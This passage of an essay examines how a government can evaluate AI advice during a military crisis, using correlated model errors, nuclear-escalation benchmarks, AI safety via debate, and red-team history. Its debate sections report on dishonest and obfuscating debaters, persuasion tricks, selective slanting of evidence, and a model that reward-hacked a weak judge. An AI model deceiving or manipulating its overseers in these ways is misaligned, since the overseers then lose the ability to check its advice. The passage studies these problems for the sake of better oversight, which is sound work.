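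ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23%. Both are Chinese models. The average across all models was 31% when the advice was for North Korea and 10% when it was for the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a nuclear strike raised the share by up to 8 percentage points. All five answers to the same question agreed in only 43% of cases, and in 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others.

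Both studies measure what a model tends to recommend and what changes its recommendation, but neither can show whether the advice was good. A model wins one of Payne's games by doing well under rules that Payne wrote, and nobody knows whether those rules reward what would work in a real crisis. Jensen and colleagues provide no correct answers or human answers for comparison, partly because experts disagree so much. They also point out that it may be appropriate to advise countries differently, since some countries' doctrines rely on early nuclear threats.

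That behaviour depends heavily on the set-up. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games, but in the benchmark it
 chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation, as did every other model tested. A game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons and a rival that is trying to win. So neither result is a reliable guide to what the same model would advise a real cabinet.

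Simulations are more useful for finding out what sways a particular advisor. The prime minister's staff could give their advisor the border crisis twenty times with the 48-hour deadline and twenty times without it, keeping every other fact the same. If it recommended mobilisation in eighteen of the runs with the deadline and six of the runs without it, the staff would know that the deadline was affecting the advice, and could then ask whether the deadline was real.

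## Does agreement between separately trained models count as confirmation?

The prime minister's staff can run their advisor twenty times, but they are still consulting a single model. They could also give the border file to models from other developers. If four more models recommend mobilising within 48 hours, the prime minister may feel that four more experts have confirmed the advice. Hill and Blair propose making such agreement between models the main test of military advice whose reasoning commanders cannot follow.

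Hill and Blair take the idea from field artillery, where two crews calculate separately how to aim the guns and the battery fires only if the results match within a set tolerance. They would have several independently developed AI systems analyse the same problem, perhaps with different algorithms or training data. A commander could act on a recommendation if the systems agreed on it. If they disagreed, people would investigate why.

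The check works for guns because both crews apply the same known laws of ballistics. Their likely mistakes are arithmetic errors, and two people rarely make the same one. The check cannot catch a mistake in the target's position, because both crews start from the same coordinates. AI advisors have no agreed theory of how a neighbouring state reacts to mobilisation, and they would probably all work from the same files. Their agreement is weaker evidence the more often they make the same mistakes.

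### From juries to correlated errors

The French mathematician Condorcet described the ideal case in his 1785 jury theorem, which assumes that each juror is right with the same probability, above 50%, and that the jurors' mistakes are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single juror, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. If each juror is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time on a jury of five and 95% of the time on a jury of fifteen.

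The theorem also works in reverse. If each juror is right only 40% of the time, a majority of fifteen is right just 21% of the time. A government can't assume that its models are right more than half the time, especially about surprise attacks, which succeed because most observers don't expect them.

Unanimity is even stronger evidence if the models make their errors independently. Suppose the prime minister initially thinks an attack is as likely as not, and five such models, each right 70% of the time, all conclude that one is coming. The odds of an attack are then (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of about 99%.

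Now suppose that on 60% of questions the five models all repeat an answer they learned from the same source, which is right 70% of the time. On the other 40% they judge separately. The chances that all five are right and that all five are wrong are

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.7⁵ = 0.487

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3⁵ = 0.181

The odds fall to 2.7 to 1, or a probability of 73%. Asking five models instead of one has raised the prime minister's confidence by only three percentage points.

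For numerical estimates there is a simple general formula. If the models' errors are equally large and have an average correlation of r, averaging n models reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent models would. This is the same correction that applies to related crises in a track record. Five models with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5 independent ones.

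| Average correlation | 5 models are worth | 15 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

However many models the government adds, the total never exceeds 1 ÷ r. At a correlation of 0.6 the limit is 1.7.

### What separately built systems get wrong together

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1970s, when some of them proposed having several teams write the same program separately and taking the majority output. Knight and Leveson tested the idea in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, who were told not to discuss the work with one another, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests,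 and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened about 126 times if their failures had been independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

Programmers who had never spoken to one another found the same parts of the problem hard. Some of their shared mistakes came from gaps in their knowledge of geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot to check for 180. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote one of the programs that had faults in common with others.

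Language models also tend to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have produced a match 33% of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so a rate somewhat above 33% is to be expected, but the reason two models agree on something false makes little difference to a leader.

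More accurate models had more similar errors. Kim and colleagues estimate that when two models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate, the rate was about 74%. Being from the same company raised the rate by only 2 percentage points. The overlap among better models may be partly because the questions they still miss are unusually misleading. Still, a government would want the best models on its panel, and their mistakes overlap most.

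When models make the same mistakes, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. But the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

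The majority vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models in Manrique and colleagues' study, so their conclusion that voting does not help is too strong. Someone who didn't know which model was best would have done better to follow the vote than to pick a model at random. But the models were right about 75% of the time on average, and a majority of 15 independent models with that average accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time, so shared errors eliminated most of the vote's potential gain.

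The same thing happens with numerical estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), 15 models made rough estimates of 529 quantities that are hard to look up. Each model answered each question about 350 times, which made it possible to split its errors into two parts. One part was the same every time the model answered a given question, and the other varied at random. Ignoring any overall bias, the squared error to expect from the average of N answers is

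shared part + random part ÷ N

so only the random part shrinks as N grows. The shared part made up about 91% of the variance for a typical model. Thirty answers from one model were therefore worth 1.1 independent ones, and they reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty of those were worth 1.65.

Combining five different models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with using five answers from one of them. But Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures, and none was significantly better than a team using only the most accurate model. All the models in this study were small, had freely available weights, and had little room to reason at length, so the figures could differ for today's best systems.

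### Pooling forecasts

An AI advisor's forecasts are probabilities, and there is a simple rule for what averaging does to them. On any single question,

Brier score of the average = average Brier score − spread of the forecasts

where the spread is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean. Suppose one model puts the chance of an invasion at 60%, another says 80%, and the invasion happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10. The pooled forecast of 70% scores 0.09, and the 0.01 improvement is exactly the spread. If both models had said 70%, pooling would have gained nothing. A panel improves on its average member only to the extent that its members disagree.

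In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at Mantic, a forecasting company, used this idea to choose a team of models for forecasting. They had five models answer 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament, then scored every permitted way of combining five forecasts. The best team used two forecasts from a model the researchers had trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

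Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but removing it from the combination lowered the score the most, by 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that each could replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and they chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on, so the reported gains are probably too large.

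Adding weak forecasters can make a team's combined forecast less accurate. In Wilson's summer results, the ten best bots almost matched the Metaculus professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. On average, when the professionals gave 50% to something that happened, the full team gave it about 44%. Teams of 30 or more also did worse than the top ten.

A government that wants a small panel could also choose it by how models reason. *Diverse by Reasoning* (Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used a program to sort 25 models into three groups by the similarity of their written reasoning on 350 maths, science and planning problems. A vote among the most typical model from each group was right on 81 of 100 yes-or-no forecasting questions, compared with 80 for a vote of all 25. It was also slightly ahead on a second set of 100 questions. About one in eight trios drawn at random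 from the same groups did as well, so the narrow win might be luck. Picking the models that differed most within each group did worse than almost all random selections on the second set, since some models are unusual because they perform poorly.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives a very different estimate of the overlap. Spiro gave 568 old Metaculus questions to GPT-4o and to versions of Claude and Gemini from the same period. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, which would make the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones. But this method exaggerates the overlap, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who independently chose random numbers between 30% and 70% would have an error correlation of about 0.95 on questions where 40% of the answers were yes.

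Spiro's other result is better evidence of a shared fault. All three models overestimated the chance of the event, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts cannot remove this error because they all err in the same direction.

### Where shared errors come from

All the leading developers train on large parts of the public internet, so a mistake that is common there can end up in every model. For example, models from five companies could all have absorbed the incomplete official story of the Cuban missile crisis. Spiro found that the three models were most biased on the subjects where human forecasters had been most biased before the release of ChatGPT. The correlation was 0.87, but with only five subject areas this could be chance. The models' lean towards yes also matches what Friedman found among NATO officials.

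Models can also be related. Developers build new models on top of old ones, or train them on another model's answers, and don't always say so. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were connected, so a prime minister who consulted both would have thought she was getting two independent opinions.

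Even unrelated models share errors if they have the same briefing. Suppose the case for mobilising rests on an intercepted message, there is a one-in-five chance that the neighbour planted it, and any model that reads it will believe it. Then agreement among a thousand models cannot justify more than 80% confidence. In the Colombian study, some questions referred to a government resolution that the models had not received. On one of those questions, none of the 15 models was correct, and on another, only one was.

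Many forecasting systems also use the same market prices. Models that have seen each other's answers are not independent either, just as the American scientists of 1941 were not independent of the British, whose conclusion about the atomic bomb they already knew. Fortuna and Bertalanič let teams of five copies of a model read one another's estimates and revise their own. After two rounds of revision, the typical disagreement had shrunk by 93%, but the shared error was almost unchanged. Anyone who saw only the final answers would therefore have put far too much trust in their agreement.

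### Choosing models that fail differently

Company names are a poor guide to whether models are independent, so a government has to measure independence. The direct way is to give the candidate models several hundred questions with known answers and look only at their mistakes. Two models that are wrong on different questions make a better pair than two that are wrong on the same ones. For forecasts, an auditor could compare each model with a good benchmark, such as the market price, and check whether two models depart from it in the same direction. This comparison avoids most of the problem with Spiro's measure.

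Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, describe a method that needs no known answers. It uses a file-compression program, which saves space by finding repeated patterns. If two texts have patterns in common, they take up less space when compressed together. With C for the compressed size, the distance between texts x and y is

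(C(x and y together) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) ÷ the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If each text compresses to 100 kilobytes and the two together to 120, the distance is 0.2. If the texts have nothing in common, they compress to 200 together and the distance is 1.

Tieman and Markou measured these distances between 38 models from their answers to 100 open-ended requests, correcting for texts that merely use the same characters equally often. They then counted the models' shared wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. After allowing for chance, shared errors were about half as common among the most distant pairs as among the closest. But when they controlled for ability and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between distance and shared errors was only −0.22. Even the most distant pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. The method could help a government rule out near-copies,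 but the government could not use it to certify that two models are independent.

No test can show that separately trained models fail independently when the failures in question are the rarest ones. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot show that separately written programs fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low. Wars are likewise too rare to show how often five models would all fail to predict one.

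A government has more control over a model's briefing than over its training text. It could give one model only the satellite images and troop reports, and another only the diplomatic cables and economic data. If both then put the risk of invasion near 30%, a single planted message cannot explain the agreement. But each model would know less and probably be less accurate. The government could also ask analysts who are not allowed to use AI. Their judgments may overlap with the models' too, since the models learned from human writing, but the analysts can call a colleague who has served in the neighbour's capital.

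### What a leader can learn from disagreement

Engineers have long used disagreement between programs as a warning. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, on which two separately written programs control the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects and the crew use backup procedures to land. On a Swedish railway network near Gothenburg, signals turn red if two programs give different results. The designers of both systems had a safe state to fall back on, but the prime minister has none, because waiting while her staff investigate means leaving the border as it is, which is one of the two options in dispute.

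Disagreement can still be useful to her, and sometimes it makes the majority more credible. The table uses the same five models, each right 70% of the time, and again assumes that she started with no view either way.

| Vote | Chance the majority is right, if the models are independent | If they repeat a shared answer on 60% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 99% | 73% |
| 4 to 1 | 93% | 93% |
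| 3 to 2 | 70% | 70% |

If the models often share a source, a vote of 4 to 1 is better evidence than a unanimous one, because the one different answer shows that the models were not all repeating a shared answer this time. This holds only if, on any given question, either all the models draw on the shared source or none do. If four of the models are closely related and only the fifth is separate, a vote of 4 to 1 is effectively a tie between two independent answers.

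Disagreement also proves that there is an error, which agreement never does. If one model puts the risk of doing nothing at 30% and another, given the same file, puts it at 8%, at least one estimate is wrong for that evidence. The staff should first put the question to each model several times, since answers can vary between runs. If the gap remains, they can ask how each model interpreted the troop movements. If the second treated them as an annual exercise, the staff can check whether there was one last year. Scoring such disputes over many questions will show which model deserves more weight, as in the cross-calibration test.

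Sometimes the models agree on the forecasts and disagree only on what to do. Two models may both estimate a 30% risk without mobilisation and 10% with it, while one recommends mobilising and the other recommends waiting because it gives more weight to the cost. The prime minister doesn't need to work out which model is right, because she decides how much cost to accept. If both had recommended mobilising, she might never have noticed that the choice depended on how much cost she would accept.

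Hill and Blair's own example raises a further difficulty with their proposal. In 1863 General Ulysses Grant planned to march his army deep into enemy territory, cut loose from its supply lines, and attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman thought the plan reckless, and it broke the military rules of the time, but it worked. If Grant had needed several independent generals to reach the same plan before he could act, he would probably have stayed where he was.

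Hill and Blair want AI for strategies that people would not think of themselves. But models that learned from the same books are most likely to converge on the advice in those books, so their agreement on a conventional plan is weak evidence. If several models separately arrived at a plan as strange as Grant's, that would be much stronger evidence, because their shared training would have made that plan less likely. Such agreement would also be rare, so a leader who accepted only advice the models agreed on would reject most good unconventional advice along with the bad. Sherman had no such agreement to rely on and, in Hill and Blair's account, followed Grant's plan because he knew and trusted him.

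## Does argument between opposing AI systems help a leader judge?

The prime minister could set two AI systems against each other instead of looking for agreement. One would argue for mobilising and the other for waiting, and each would attack the other's case. She or her staff would then decide which was more convincing. Researchers call this debate. They usually compare it with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it, much as a leader might question a single advisor.

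*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. A human judge picks the winner of each debate, and training reinforces the winner's behavior. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent has to expose only one false part. If the claim is true, both systems do best by being honest, and a judge who knows far less than they do can still pick the right side.

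### How a large dispute becomes a small one

Irving and colleagues use prime numbers as an example. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose an AI system falsely says there are 80,000, and the judge can test a single number but cannot count that far. The system must also say how many primes lie below 500,000 and how many lie between 500,000 and one million. Those two answers have to add up to 80,000, so at least one is false, and an opposing system with the true counts can point to it. The first system then has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds the two systems are arguing about one number, which the judge can test.

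The judge sees only a tiny part of the full argument, but the opponent chose it as the weakest part. In the border crisis, a dispute over whether waiting carries a 30% risk might narrow to whether fuel convoys are moving towards the border. The staff could settle that question with a photograph, even though they could not have reproduced the 30% estimate.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment. A program that saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit named the digit correctly 59% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing which pixels to show it, the honest one won 89% of the time. They were less sure about human judges, because if a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other debater may never change the judge's mind.

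### Errors that neither side can find

An honest debater has to find the false step in a dishonest opponent's argument, and sometimes nobody can. Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*) ran debates between people on physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. They called such arguments "obfuscated".

Their simplest example uses a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it has smaller factors, but nobody knew what they were. A liar who says it has none picks a number X and claims that no factor is below X and that none is above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but cannot say which without working out where the factors are.

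A liar can produce such errors without knowing where they are. The liar picks, say, ten supporting claims, each of which is probably true if the conclusion is right and has an even chance of being true if it is wrong. If the conclusion is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand. The argument then almost certainly contains a false claim, but neither debater knows which one it is.

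An argument that fails because of one false step can still look sound to a judge. If it has 100 steps and exactly one is false, a judge who checks a step at random will find nothing wrong 99% of the time, and would have to check 95 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the error. Arguments are much easier to check when their conclusions can survive some false steps. If a conclusion failed only when at least 30 of the 100 steps were false, nine random checks of a failed argument would find a false step about 97% of the time.

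*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate to deal with this problem. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability and does not have to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover does not know where its own error is, it cannot show that any particular probability is wrong. The estimator can therefore give 99% to each of 100 independent steps and still put the chance that the whole argument is right at only 37%.

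Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power than the prover has. (A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem.) But small doubts about many parts of a true argument can defeat it. An honest prover is certain to win only if its argument is stable, meaning small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not greatly change the conclusion.

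The procedure rejects unstable arguments, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as erring on the side of safety. That makes sense for a developer deciding whether to reward an answer in training. It helps the prime minister less, because rejecting an unstable argument for mobilising may be more dangerous than accepting it.

### Human judges

Early experiments gave mixed results. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. Debate did better when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In debates between people, Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges were right 84% of the time, against 74% with consultancy, in which a single person argues for one answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between AI systems raised human accuracy from 60% to 88%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues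 (2024) found that debate had little benefit over letting an AI judge answer alone when the judge had the same information as the debaters. The prime minister's staff are closer to the judges in Kenton's study, because they have the same files as the advisor.

Leaders also start with opinions, and more recent experiments have used judges who do too. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people with strong mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and asked them to judge disputed factual claims. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

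Single consultants were persuasive whether or not they were right. When a consultant contradicted them, judges who had started with the wrong answer switched to the right one 75% of the time, and judges who had started with the right answer abandoned it 51% of the time. The judges' stated confidence had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. The consultancy score is worse than they would have got by always answering 50%.

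In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) also had single AI assistants argue for assigned answers. When people never learned whether their answers were correct, assistants that had always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for assistants that had always argued for the right one.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies, with 507 human judges in five experiments. The debates covered ten little-known developments in science and technology. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger aircraft or had only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended a different answer, in three turns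 of up to 100 words. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. The judges chose an answer before and after the debate.

| Procedure | Right before | Right after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | no |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | no |
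| Debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | yes |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | yes |

Ordinary debate clearly moved judges toward the right answer, but few had it to begin with. Of the 92 judges, 38 were correct before the debate and 53 after. Tossing a coin would produce 53 or more correct answers about 9% of the time. The nine-point gap between debate and consultancy afterwards could also easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

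The result for weighted voting is stronger, since coin tosses would do that well less than 1% of the time. But Carro and colleagues obtained it by regrouping judges from the other debate experiments rather than running a new one, and weighted voting beat the simple vote by only two groups out of 72. Letting the judges discuss the debate among themselves did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. This suggests having cabinet ministers write down their verdicts and confidence separately before anyone speaks. Confidence was a useful but imperfect guide, since judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were wrong a quarter of the time.

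A skilled debater can also win votes without better evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some versions, one side used professional jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a strategically placed early claim. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) and could help either the right side or the wrong one. Liu and colleagues had kept only versions that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the average trick would probably have a smaller effect. But training a debater to win would select effective tricks in much the same way.

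### Debaters who are more capable than the judge

A government could let another AI system judge the debate, but weaker AI judges have gained less from debate than people have. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop may be due to chance, and that of the small model Gemma fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so debate had little to add. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges who had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while outvoted judges who had the wrong answer switched to the right one only 18% of the time.

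*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps. The debaters solved programming and logic problems that were difficult for the weaker AI judges. One system proposed an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a scale that equally weights recognising right and wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two.

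In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two failures, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. One judge had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16–31% under debate. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the prime minister's staff could check that both conditions hold before relying on a critic. They could also save time by stopping after one critique, which Elasky and colleagues found gave almost all of the benefit.

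Training can make a critic more useful or more misleading. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. Without a critic, the trained model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then stayed much closer to that peak. In early runs without a word limit, however, the critic's replies grew much longer and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but also made it harder for the critic to explain a complicated objection.

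In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often debate would let a weaker judge successfully oversee a stronger AI. They measured general ability on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player 400 points ahead should win about 91% of games. With a gap of 400 points, they estimate that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, even with the best chain of intermediate AI overseers, compared with 50% for guessing. More capable debaters were not noticeably better at fooling a given judge, but less capable judges were easier to fool. The estimate may not apply directly to a cabinet, because it comes from curves fitted to AI judges' results, and Carro and colleagues' human judges did benefit from much more capable debaters.

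### From known answers to strategy

All of these experiments used questions with known answers, because researchers needed those answers to score the judges. The prime minister's question has no known answer, and her debate may depend on something she cannot check, such as whether the neighbour's president is bluffing. Lindemann and Tizard's dispute similarly depended on German morale, and Singleton could not settle it.

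Much strategic reasoning also combines many weak clues, and a debate that focuses on one of them can mislead. If six independent clues each double the odds of an attack, the six together multiply the odds by 64. An opponent who completely refutes one clue wins that exchange, but the other five still multiply the odds by 32. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak clue only if the other debater has overstated it. They add that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

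Debate is better suited to the part of a recommendation that depends on values. In another of Irving and colleagues' examples, two systems argue over whether a traveller should go on holiday to Alaska or Bali. One points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that a faster passport service is available. The debaters supply facts the traveller had overlooked, and the traveller decides which holiday sounds better. A prime minister can likewise decide how much economic damage she would accept to reduce the risk of invasion, once the debaters have described the costs.

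A debate can do harm even when the judge reaches the correct verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can win honestly while choosing among true arguments to influence what the judge believes about something else. In the paper's mathematical model, a slant too slight to lose the debate can have a large effect over many rounds. For example, a system that correctly argued for waiting could keep choosing evidence that made a particular ally look unreliable.

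A government could at least find out whether debate improves its own forecasts. Officials would write down a probability for an event, read a debate about it, and write down a new probability. After a few hundred events, they could compare the Brier scores from before and after the debates to see whether the debates had helped. None of the experiments described here did this. Such a trial would test debate on political questions, though it couldn't test forecasts about the option that the leader rejects.

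### Devil's advocates and rival teams

Governments organised disagreement among their advisers long before AI. In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed multiple advocacy, in which officials with different views argue in front of the president while a neutral official makes sure each view gets a fair hearing. George thought this would work only if the advocates had roughly equal information, skill and influence, if the president took part, and if there was enough time. A deadline of 48 hours leaves little time, and officials who argued against an AI adviser might not be its equals.

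*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI and human persuasion in short text conversations about British policy. AI moved people's views by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, while ordinary people who had come through a three-week persuasion tournament moved them by about 7. An official who has to oppose an AI advisor may therefore need help from another AI system.

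Leaders can also listen to dissent without taking it seriously. In the 1960s George Ball, a senior State Department official, sincerely opposed escalating the war in Vietnam. James Thomson, who had worked on the White House staff, wrote in 1968 that the administration came to treat Ball as its in-house devil's advocate. This let Ball feel he had done his duty and his colleagues feel they had heard the other side.

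In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better ideas than groups in which someone had been told to play devil's advocate, even when the devil's advocate really held the view in question. An AI system with an assigned side is also a devil's advocate. It would object to any plan, so the prime minister learns little from its objection. She would learn something from the objection of a critic that is free to agree or disagree, like the one in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.

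Israeli military intelligence failed to foresee the attack by Egypt and Syria in October 1973, largely because its analysts were convinced that Egypt would not fight until it had better weapons. Military intelligence then set up a small, permanent office to argue against the prevailing assessment. The office still existed in October 2023, when Hamas surprised Israel. One failure does not show that the office was useless, since its successes may be secret. But having the office did not guarantee that leaders would act on a warning.

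The best-known American exercise shows that critics can be more wrong than the people they criticise. In 1976 the CIA let outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet military power. The panel on Soviet aims, led by the historian Richard Pipes, consisted largely of people who already thought the CIA too complacent. They reasonably criticised the agency for assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. But they also forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, roughly twice the number it actually had. When they found no evidence of a new kind of submarine detector, they suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one. The critics had argued that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet threat, but a later CIA review found that the agency's own estimates had exaggerated the growth of Soviet nuclear forces.

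The red team before the raid on Abbottabad had a narrower task. In April 2011 American officials asked a few analysts to challenge the evidence that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in that Pakistani town. According to published accounts, the CIA's lead analyst was at least 90% sure he was there, and the red team's estimates ranged from 40% to 60%. President Obama treated the odds as roughly even and ordered the raid anyway. Bin Laden was there, but that outcome was less than twice as likely under an estimate of 90% as under one of 50%, so it is only weak evidence for the higher estimate. The red team's main contribution was to make Obama ask whether the raid would still be worth the risk at much lower odds.

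### What it means for a plan to survive

A plan that survives criticism is more likely to be sound, but how much more depends on the critic. Imagine that the prime minister thinks a plan is as likely to be sound as fatally flawed. Her critic finds the flaw in 80% of flawed plans and wrongly defeats 10% of sound ones. If the plan survives, the chance that it is sound rises to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2) = 82%

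If the critic finds only 20% of fatal flaws, the chance rises to just 53%. The two debates might look equally fierce to the leader, so she cannot judge the critic by the transcript.

The leader's staff can estimate the critic's success rate by planting serious errors in some old plans, mixing these with sound plans, and counting how many errors the critic finds and how many sound plans it rejects. But they can plant only errors they can think of. A critic trained on the same text as the advisor may share the advisor's mistakes, and both systems may fail to find an error in a very long argument. A critic that finds 80% of planted errors could therefore find far fewer of the errors that matter most.

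When the critic does find a flaw, its success rate matters much less. If it objects that the mobilisation timetable depends on a railway bridge that closed last year, the staff can check whether the bridge is open.

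## How much is settled by checking the facts that advice rests on?

The prime minister's staff can look for closed bridges themselves, without waiting for a critic. They can ask the advisor to list the premises of its advice to mobilise, which are the statements that the advice depends on and that could each be true or false by itself. The staff cannot reproduce the estimate of a 30% risk, but they may be able to find out whether ammunition has reached the border.

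### Four kinds of premise

| Kind | Example | Who could check it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present fact | The neighbour has moved ammunition to depots near the border | Satellite analysts, border guards | Photographs, a second source |
| Causal generalisation | Armies rarely attack a defender who has already mobilised | Historians, military researchers | Past cases, chosen by a rule |
| Adversary's intention | The neighbour's president is willing to fight over the border province | Diplomats and spies, but never with certainty | Indirect signs |
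| Value | Lowering the risk of invasion is worth the economic damage | The prime minister and her cabinet | Deciding how much damage they would accept |

Facts about the present are the easiest to check, although the neighbour may hide some and fake others. Causal generalisations are harder to check, because researchers can only compare them with other crises, and the answer depends on which crises they count. Intentions are harder still, because the neighbour's president may not have told anyone, or may not have decided.

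The value premise is true if the government would accept that cost, and the government knows this at least as well as any expert. But the advisor may have assumed an answer without listing it, so the staff should ask what cost and harm it used.

One sentence of advice often mixes several kinds of claim. For example, "The neighbour is preparing to attack" combines a fact about the neighbour's ammunition with a guess about what the ammunition is for. The staff should split such sentences before they check anything. Otherwise, a photograph of the ammunition will seem to confirm the guess too.

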